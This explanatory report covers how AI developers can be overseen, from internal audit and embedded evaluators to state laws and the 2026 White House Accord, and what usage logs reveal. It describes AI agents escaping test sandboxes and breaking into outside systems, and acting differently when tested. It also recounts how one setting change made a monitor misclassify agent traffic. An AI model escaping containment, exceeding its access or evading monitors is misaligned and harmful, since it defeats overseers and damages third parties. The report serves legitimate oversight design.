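# Designing independent oversight of AI developers and the logging of AI use

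## Background: who checks AI developers, and what usage logs are

Independent oversight of AI developers means that people outside an AI company check how it builds, tests and uses its models. A model is a trained program, like those behind chatbots, that takes in text or other data and produces text, computer code or actions. A usage log is a record of who or what used a model, when, with what input and output, and with which tools and permissions. This report covers both subjects because outside checkers need evidence of what an AI system did, and much of it is in the logs.

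Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the best current level, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Outsiders who checked these companies used to see little more than a model shortly before its release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on outside audits. Companies, evaluators, critics and officials still disagree about most of the details.

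### What a developer does with a model before and after release

A developer trains a model on very large amounts of data, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Along the way, staff save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given stage, and test how capable and how dangerous they are. After release, customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. The company watches for misuse, adjusts the safeguards and works on the next version.

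A company's own staff use a model before customers do, often well before release, for research, coding, testing and operations. This is internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call it internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released. In 2024, Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models produce most of the code at major AI companies.

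Internal use differs from customer use in ways that matter to an overseer. The internal version of a model may lack the public version's safeguards and have wider permissions on the company's computers. It may also help build its successor. Stix and colleagues worry that a model doing that work could covertly pursue its own goals, gaining access and resources before anyone noticed. They acknowledged in 2025 that nobody outside the companies had evidence either way on how carefully internal use was supervised.

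Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 refers to two internal models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely. The commentary also lists an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, instead of only answering a question.) People know about this instance because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and no outsider could have found it by testing the public product.

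### Four ways of checking

Most outside checks so far have tested a model through an interface. The evaluator sends requests, often to a checkpoint that the developer has not yet released, and studies the replies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, has tested a model this way. An interface test can show what a model can do, but it gives the tester little information about what the company's staff do with the model or which internal systems it can reach. A model that can tell a test from real use, and is capable of deception, could also behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, calls this problem evaluation awareness.

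An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion, much as an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules. Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 state law, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. This kind of audit examines the company's conduct, but an auditor who works mainly from documents may miss a practice that nobody wrote down.

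In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester could make the system misclassify an internal agent's traffic by changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer they run on. A monitor was then much less likely to look at that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

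Charnock and colleagues cite this case to argue that some faults are visible only from inside. But one person examined part of one system, which is weak evidence of how much such assessments would catch in general. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent system and had also found a number of new vulnerabilities.

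Under government supervision, public officials check the developer, ideally with legal power to enter its premises, demand documents and order changes. The usual model is bank supervision, where examiners may work alongside the bank's own staff. The United States has only a mild version for AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for national security risks, for up to a month before public release. Newsday reported that developers may choose whether to take part, which makes the vetting closer to testing by invitation than to supervision.

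Even with these checks, the company still does the daily work of safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them, because internal teams know their own systems best. This view suits the industry, but it is hard to dispute, because a handful of outside assessors cannot read everything that thousands of agents do. They can examine whether the company's own monitoring works, but they need records to do so.

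### One log entry, field by field

The entry below comes from an imaginary developer whose agent was working overnight on a software test inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

| Field | Value in the entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 August 2026, 02:17:43 UTC | When the agent took this step |
| Account | eval-runner-12 | The account that called the model, here a program's and not a person's |
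| Started by | Employee 4471 | The staff login that launched the job |
| Model | R-31, checkpoint 9, unreleased | The exact version in use |
| Session | Job 88213, step 214 | The link to the other steps of the same job |
| Input | Notice of a failed download, with the instruction to continue | What the model received |
| Output | A sentence about trying another address | What the model wrote |
| Tool use | A command requesting a file from an outside server | What the agent did |
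| Permissions | Read and write inside the sandbox; no internet | What the developer meant to allow |
| Result | Connection opened; 4.2 megabytes came back | What followed |
| Monitor | Score 0.31, alarm at 0.70; no human review | How suspicious an automated check found the step |

From this entry, an investigator can tell that the agent reached the internet at a known minute although its permissions did not allow it, so either the sandbox had a hole or someone had set it up wrongly. The automated monitor examined the step and let it pass. The investigator can use the session number to find the 213 steps before it and might see where the agent began looking for a way out. Because the entry names the exact checkpoint, the investigator can also ask the developer to run that version again.

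The investigator also cannot tell from the entry who launched the job, since a thief using employee 4471's stolen login would have left the same number. The reason for the agent's behaviour is unclear too, because the model's sentence about another address is only text it produced and may be a poor guide to what caused the behaviour. The entry does not include the contents of the 4.2 megabytes or show what happened on the outside server, whose owner would have to supply those records. One entry is also not enough to establish whether fifty other agents did the same thing that night, or whether somebody altered the entry later.

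The hardest problems to notice in a usage log are missing entries and miscategorized ones. The flaw METR found at Anthropic caused the second problem by making an internal agent's traffic look like something else.

How much of this an investigator can get depends on two choices made long before an incident: what data the provider retains and who has custody of the logs. Some customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them, so the input and output rows in a log of their use would be blank. Custody means physically holding the logs and the keys that decrypt them. If the developer alone has custody, an investigator sees only what the developer hands over.

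### Why access is also power

Letting overseers see everything and having companies log everything would be risky, because the information could also be misused. The invented entry, for example, reveals the name of an unreleased model and a hole in a sandbox, which would be useful to a rival or an intruder. A log of customers' use would be even more sensitive, since it would include questions about illnesses, lawsuits and political plans, and the private code of whole companies.

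Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not simply publish its safety evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the material to a few evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. This moves the risk to the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers who gained an evaluator's deeper access might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor. They think working on site with company devices reduces that danger, though evaluators then also overhear things that nobody meant to share.

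Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need confidentiality, because a test is useful only while its questions stay hidden from the developer. Both sides therefore have legitimate reasons to limit what the other can see, and a developer that cites confidentiality is not always making an excuse.

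With governments, the worry is control rather than leaks, because officials who see the strongest models before everyone else, under unpublished rules, have an advantage as well as a duty. On 9 September 2026, a group of AI policy advocates wrote to President Trump about the framework behind the June order. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems, and asked him to publish the framework.

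The company's own leaders have the same advantage, with fewer formalities. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario, with no actual case behind it, in which a developer whose internal systems sped up its own research might accumulate enough power, unseen, to disrupt democratic institutions. The scenario illustrates what concentration of power means here, which is that a few people gain control over AI systems, or over information about their use, and others cannot check that control. In such a situation, a log that let a board catch an executive misusing a model could also let that executive, or an official with access to it, find out which employees had been asking awkward questions.

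### From early proposals to the pledges of September 2026

The idea of an auditor with special access is older than today's chatbots. Charnock and colleagues trace it to a 2020 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues to give independent auditors privileged and secure access to confidential information, so that they could verify developers' claims.

In practice, self-regulation came first. In 2023, companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety policies describing how developers will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. These policies allowed for outside evaluation but committed the companies to little of it. Anthropic's current version provides for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for third-party evaluation "when available and feasible".

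Many people assumed that METR was already auditing AI developers. Its team had tested GPT-4 and Claude, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, before their release. METR later clarified that it had audited neither model, and described the tests as informal pilots of what an audit might involve. The testers worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what they found, and nobody had formally committed to act on their findings. OpenAI had not given them the final version of GPT-4.

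Security incidents in the summer of 2026 made the gap hard to ignore. In July, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its own models, during cybersecurity tests, had reached the internet through misconfigured environments and entered the live systems of three organisations. News of a similar case at Meta followed in August. All these incidents involved unauthorised access to other people's computers, and they began during developers' internal tests, which interface testers could not see.

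Amodei (2026) responded with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because a more capable swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. His plan begins with embedded evaluators who have ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Companies in democratic countries, and then governments worldwide, would build on that verification to coordinate, since nobody will trust a promise to slow down that can't be verified. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately,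 and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and observed that the man proposing the rules ran the company that was winning the race. This objection concerns who writes the terms for embedded evaluators, not whether they are useful. Six days after the essay, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them.

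On 29 September 2026 the White House introduced its own framework, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms more critically, as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signed text had no dates, and the companies agreed on some only in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026)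 noted that the pledges remained voluntary.

The Accord's promise was also easier for companies to keep than the ones their chief executives had made earlier that month. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November and presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged, and noted that OpenAI had not mentioned that pledge.

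## Choosing the kind of oversight body

OpenAI's outside assessors work under agreements with OpenAI, and a company can let such agreements lapse if it dislikes its assessors. Other arrangements make an overseer's position more secure. A company can set up its own audit department or assign the work to a board committee, and a legislature can license private assessors or create a public supervisor. These bodies differ in who appoints them, what they can demand, whether they can block a company's actions and who can dismiss them.

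### An internal audit department

An internal audit department checks whether its own company's controls work, and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies have had such departments for decades, but few AI developers promise one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only the published policies, so some companies may have internal auditors they do not mention.

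*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices a developer would face, beginning with what to audit. Auditors could examine the models, for example whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it should; the systems around the models, such as logging, access controls and incident response; or governance, meaning who may approve a release and who may overrule them. Findings about a model require the most resources to obtain and become outdated soonest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about governance require fewer resources and last longer, but they can be misleading. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures on paper, but attackers broke in through a known software flaw that it had left unpatched.

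The developer must also decide who employs the auditors. An in-house team knows the systems and keeps secrets within the company, though outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs to see sensitive material and may not understand it. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can then stay with the executive, but the specialists may have to accept some claims without checking them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence.

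Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. AI companies release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to a figure cited by Gomez and colleagues, so about three releases would come between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues would keep the annual cycle for governance and stable systems, audit models and fast-changing controls more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in ability, and add quick six-to-eight-week reviews when something goes wrong. Automated checks could run continuously, but their initial cost would be high.

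In principle, internal auditors can ask for anything the company has, which is more than any outsider can expect. But they cannot stop a project themselves. If they warn the board and it sides with the chief executive, the matter ends there unless somebody reports it outside the company.

### A board committee or a trust

A board committee has the authority that auditors lack. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its CEO, Sam Altman, as a member, and made it independent that September, without him. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

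The foundation's board chooses the committee's members and can replace them. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the committee is less separate from the business than the word "foundation" suggests. The committee's members are part-time and depend on management for most of their information.

The power to halt a release also leaves internal use uncovered, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. To act on such concerns, a committee would need to hear them and have authority over internal use.

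Anthropic put its check outside the board, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They cannot veto a model, so their influence depends on which directors they pick and how those directors vote. As Anthropic designed it, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trust protects Anthropic's stated mission against ordinary shareholder pressure, but it is poorly placed to notice day-to-day faults in a monitoring system.

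### A private evaluator under contract

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical skill that most directors lack. The developer chooses them, the contract determines what they may ask for, and either side can usually decline to renew it. They can stop the developer only if the contract gives them that power, although a critical public report can embarrass a company into acting.

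In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for making this kind of work more like a financial audit. Like Anthropic, they think some safety evidence has to stay confidential, and they add that much of it takes an expert to interpret. Their auditor would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and lapse when they stopped being true.

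They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how far to trust an audit:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less reason to rely on the company's statements, and covers risks across the company.
- **Level 3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
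- **Level 4** would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. It is also not yet possible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier developers in general and Level 2, as a near-term goal, for those closest to the state of the art. Even Level 2 would leave some room for a company to deceive its auditor. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already do this kind of work and would get more of it if the recommendations were adopted. The Hugging Face attack, which happened six months after the paper came out, supports their argument for looking beyond released products.

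They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. The new body could withdraw accreditation from auditors whose work was poor.

### An independent verification organisation

An independent verification organisation is a private evaluator that a public authority has approved. The developer may still hire it, but the authority decides whether it is fit for the work and can withdraw its approval. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, under which a state agency will approve such organisations, though no developer has to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five organisations. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo assessment every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses.

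*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how the approval could give a verifier some leverage. Before testing, the verifier would write down the question, the version of the system and the evidence it needed, and the approving authority would check that the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a final, binding decision. If the evidence still did not arrive, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding documents. The verifier could not halt anything itself, but it would pass serious findings to a regulator or court.

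Much of this machinery does not exist yet, as the paper acknowledges, and its authors belong to organisations with a stake in the market for evaluation. They disagree with Brundage and colleagues about what to check, and think a finding should apply to one version of a system in one defined use. The same model might draft emails at one firm and screen job applicants at another, and only the second use may need an independent check. They worry that bills focused on catastrophic risk at a few large developers will produce verifiers who can answer those developers' questions but can't help a hospital or an employer.

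That complaint is reasonable for oversight of AI as a whole, but it is a poor guide to overseeing a developer, because a verifier who certifies one product in one setting learns little about an unreleased model that the company's engineers are using internally. A country could license both kinds of check without making one organisation do both.

### A government supervisor

A government supervisor gets its powers from law, and the developer can neither choose nor dismiss it. The United States has no such supervisor for AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the voluntary review under the June executive order gives the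 government no authority to approve or block a launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have promised embedded evaluators, disagree about how much power the government should have over releases. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares their proposals of June 2026. Under Anthropic's plan, modelled on aircraft certification, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. OpenAI would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block the model, and the company could release it if they missed a deadline. Khan points out that the strength of OpenAI's version therefore depends on the agency having enough staff to finish on time.

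Khan also questions whether private firms should do the assessing. With only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up than a new industry of assessors, and more independent. The government has classified intelligence and secure computers that no private evaluator can match, but it lacks people who know the newest evaluation methods.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposes a middle way. A few people from a third-party organisation would work permanently inside each developer, reading its internal messages and logs and talking to its executives, with the backing of the government and a direct line to its agencies. They would also investigate incidents when the government asked. Leicht gives several reasons for not sending officials:

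- The government does not have enough experts.
- Departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and expertise built up in the losing department would go to waste.
- Developers' safety staff already know and talk to the private evaluators.
- Officials inside private companies would intrude too far, in the way that Communist Party representatives do in Chinese firms.

Leicht would start without a law. The White House would tell the companies what it wanted, and they would comply because they feared the consequences of refusing. This could begin immediately, but it depends on informal pressure from whoever is president. Leicht admits that it replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another, and would prefer legislation. The evaluators might also grow too friendly with the companies hosting them. Leicht expects a government mandate to make them bolder, which is plausible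 but untested.

### The bodies compared

The table lists the board committee and the trust separately because they work differently. The entries for verification organisations and government supervisors describe the usual design, since the details vary by law.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may demand | Can it stop anything? | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | The board, through a chief audit executive | In principle, anything the company has | No, but the board it reports to can | The board |
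| Board committee (OpenAI) | The foundation's board | Reports and briefings from management | Yes, a model's release | The foundation's board |
| Trust (Anthropic) | The serving trustees | What its agreement with the company provides | No, but it elects directors who can | The trustees, by choosing someone else; a supermajority of stockholders can rewrite its terms |
| Private evaluator | The developer | What the contract allows | Not normally | The developer, by ending or not renewing the contract |
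| Independent verification organisation | A public authority approves it; the developer usually hires it | The evidence its task requires, if the law provides for that | No; it reports to those who can | The authority, by withdrawing approval; the developer may be able to hire another |
| Government supervisor | The government, under a statute | What the statute allows, often documents, interviews and entry to premises | Yes, if the statute says so | The government or legislature, never the developer |

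The bodies with the most detailed knowledge have the least power to act on it. An internal auditor can read the logs but has to persuade a board to halt a release, and the board may never learn what the logs contain. A sensible arrangement therefore needs at least two bodies and a way for them to share information.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Officials have long worked inside private banking and nuclear power companies, and people who want overseers inside AI companies often cite both industries.

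American law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank has no say in who examines it. At the largest banks, some examiners work on the premises all year. An examiner cannot close a bank alone, but the examiner's agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives.

An evaluator inside an AI company has a badge and a contract but, unlike a bank examiner, no supervisory agency to back them up. The evaluator also has fewer established standards to measure against. Banks must meet numerical capital requirements, and examiners have had generations to learn what a bad loan book looks like. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure whether people are losing control of an AI system, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, but their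 agency can still compel a bank to act. A private evaluator has little leverage except publication. Even a supervisor with full legal powers can be too slow. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still unresolved.

Nuclear power offers a closer match to "employee-like access". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency for reactor safety, has normally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Its rules have long required the owner to give them an office and, once they have met the plant's security and radiation requirements, the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors do not run the reactor or order it to shut down, but the Commission can suspend a licence at once if necessary for safety. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*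 (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts such inspectors, who see monitoring data in real time, with AI regulators, who learn about internal systems mostly when a company decides to tell them.

The comparison with nuclear inspection fails because AI models are harder to inspect than reactors. A reactor needs a licence to operate, and the licence sets limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure, which an inspector can read from instruments. An American AI developer needs no federal licence to train a model or use it internally. A reactor also stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas a developer can alter a model every day and run thousands of copies in distant data centres. Two inspectors based at headquarters would see very little of this without good logs. But an AI regulator could easily adopt the nuclear rule against warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

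### What law and pledges require now

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states in requiring audits of AI developers. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires an annual audit of frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, though the law names no authority to approve them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold,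 the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and does not require audits. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office of another reasonable schedule. Developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they can comply by disclosing that none were involved.

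In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and following a Code of Practice is one way to meet them. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and find none. If they find none, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Gomez and colleagues add that signatories must make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company's risk management is adequate, which an internal audit department could provide. The European Commission can enforce the Act's duties on these providers from 2 August 2026.

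The White House Accord has the nearest deadlines. According to Stan, each of the six signatories has agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The agreement sets no date for the auditors' work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

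A company can comply with several of these rules while outsiders learn little about the models it uses internally. Kwon and Casper examined US and EU laws and proposals as of January 2026 and found three ways internal use could escape oversight.

The first problem is unclear scope. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act both require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban deployment by companies that failed to comply, but it defines deployment as letting a model out of the developer's custody, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban.

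Timing causes another gap. A company might assess an internal model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day in February. Each change looks minor, and the company itself decides which changes count as substantial. By the time the next quarterly summary is due, the assessment may no longer describe the model the company is using.

The last gap is that regulators lack information. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. Under the EU's Code, companies are expected to submit a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market, so for purely internal models regulators mostly see a high-level description of the companies' procedures. Powers to demand more information are of limited use when officials do not know that a model exists.

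Kwon and Casper wrote before Illinois created its audit requirement. From 2028, those audits could supply some of the missing verification if auditors examine how a company uses its models internally as well as the models it sells. Incident-reporting rules also help, but only after something has gone wrong.

### Two developers, two combinations

Suppose one developer has 5,000 staff, $3 billion in revenue and thousands of internal agents running at any time, while another has 100 staff, $40 million in revenue and one model near the frontier.

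The larger company can afford an internal audit department. Fifteen auditors would make up 0.3% of its staff, and a chief audit executive could bring in specialists for the hardest technical work. The department should report to a board committee of outside directors. That committee should have power over internal use as well as releases, so that it could stop a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. An outside evaluator should also work permanently inside the company, because the auditors depend on the company for their careers and the directors are rarely there. Illinois law also requires the company to be audited annually from 2028.

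These bodies should catch one another's failures. If the internal auditors find that some agents' activity is missing from the logs, they tell the committee, which orders a repair and restricts the agents until it is done. The outside evaluator then tests the repair, and the annual auditor later checks whether these steps followed the company's policy. If the committee doesn't act on the finding, the evaluator still knows about it and needs a way to report it to a government agency. At present, whether the evaluator can do so depends on its contract, which is the strongest reason to add a public supervisor for companies of this size.

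The same arrangement would be too large for the smaller developer, since fifteen auditors would be 15% of its staff. Even a three-week assessment involving ten employees would occupy a tenth of its staff, compared with 0.2% of the larger developer's. The smaller developer would do better to outsource internal audit to a firm that reports to one or two outside directors. Gomez and colleagues report that Monzo, a British online bank, began this way in 2018, then used a mix of outside and in-house auditors, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. The outside auditors could work on the developer's premises and devices to limit the security risk.

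The smaller company should not cut testing of the model itself or protection of its weights. A model built by 100 people can be just as dangerous as one built by a larger company, and it may be easier to steal. A private evaluator should therefore test each major version before staff use it widely, and again before release. Illinois will not require any of this, because the company's revenue is far below the threshold. Federal review is voluntary, and it is hard to plan for because the government was keeping its framework private as of August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Until that changes, the outside directors and the company's customers are best placed to insist on the tests. The directors should move to the larger company's arrangement as internal agents multiply, even if the headcount stays at 100.

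## Keeping the overseers independent of the developer

An outside evaluator is useful only if it will report bad news about the company that gave it access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a practical test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff list every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Evaluators can fail this test without taking bribes. A developer can influence them through money, access, the choice of who does the work, job offers and friendship, and an honest team may still be too small to challenge what the developer tells it.

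### Money from the developer

A payment from the developer to the evaluator is the plainest sign of financial dependence, and any other business between them increases that dependence. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture involves both. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that a pooled fund or a government should pay for independent evaluation, but that it would pay directly because neither source of funding existed yet.

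Kalkar and colleagues compare developer-paid evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. An AI developer could likewise look for a more lenient evaluator if it can hire a different one next year.

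On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, a group of twelve evaluation organisations published an open letter with rules that would have prohibited the deal. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar frontier companies from owning or governing their evaluators, from having other significant business with them, and from paying them according to what they find. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop AI evaluators from selling advice on fixing the faults they report, just as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stops audit firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

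METR takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, and relies mainly on other donations. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the AI Security Institute, which is a British government body, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

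### Access that the developer can withdraw

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for future access. The best evidence of how this dependence affects evaluators comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR assessed whether the companies' agents could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

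The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected both the design of the exercise and its judgement calls:

- Any company could leave without the public learning of it, until it approved the use of its private information.
- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting the companies' redactions.
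- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators have been so candid. Still, readers have to take METR's word that the missing claims were minor, and they cannot know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. No company had to threaten METR to get these concessions, so an evaluator's lack of complaints is poor evidence that it feels free to complain. The terms of the evaluation are a better guide, such as whether a developer can drop out without readers being told or end the evaluator's access at will.

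In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Even with both, a developer could still decline to invite the evaluator back. A multi-year contract would help, and a law giving evaluators a right of entry would help more.

### The developer's choice of evaluators and staff

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, agreed to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI from early December 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI pays no fee but provides computing, devices and workspace. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

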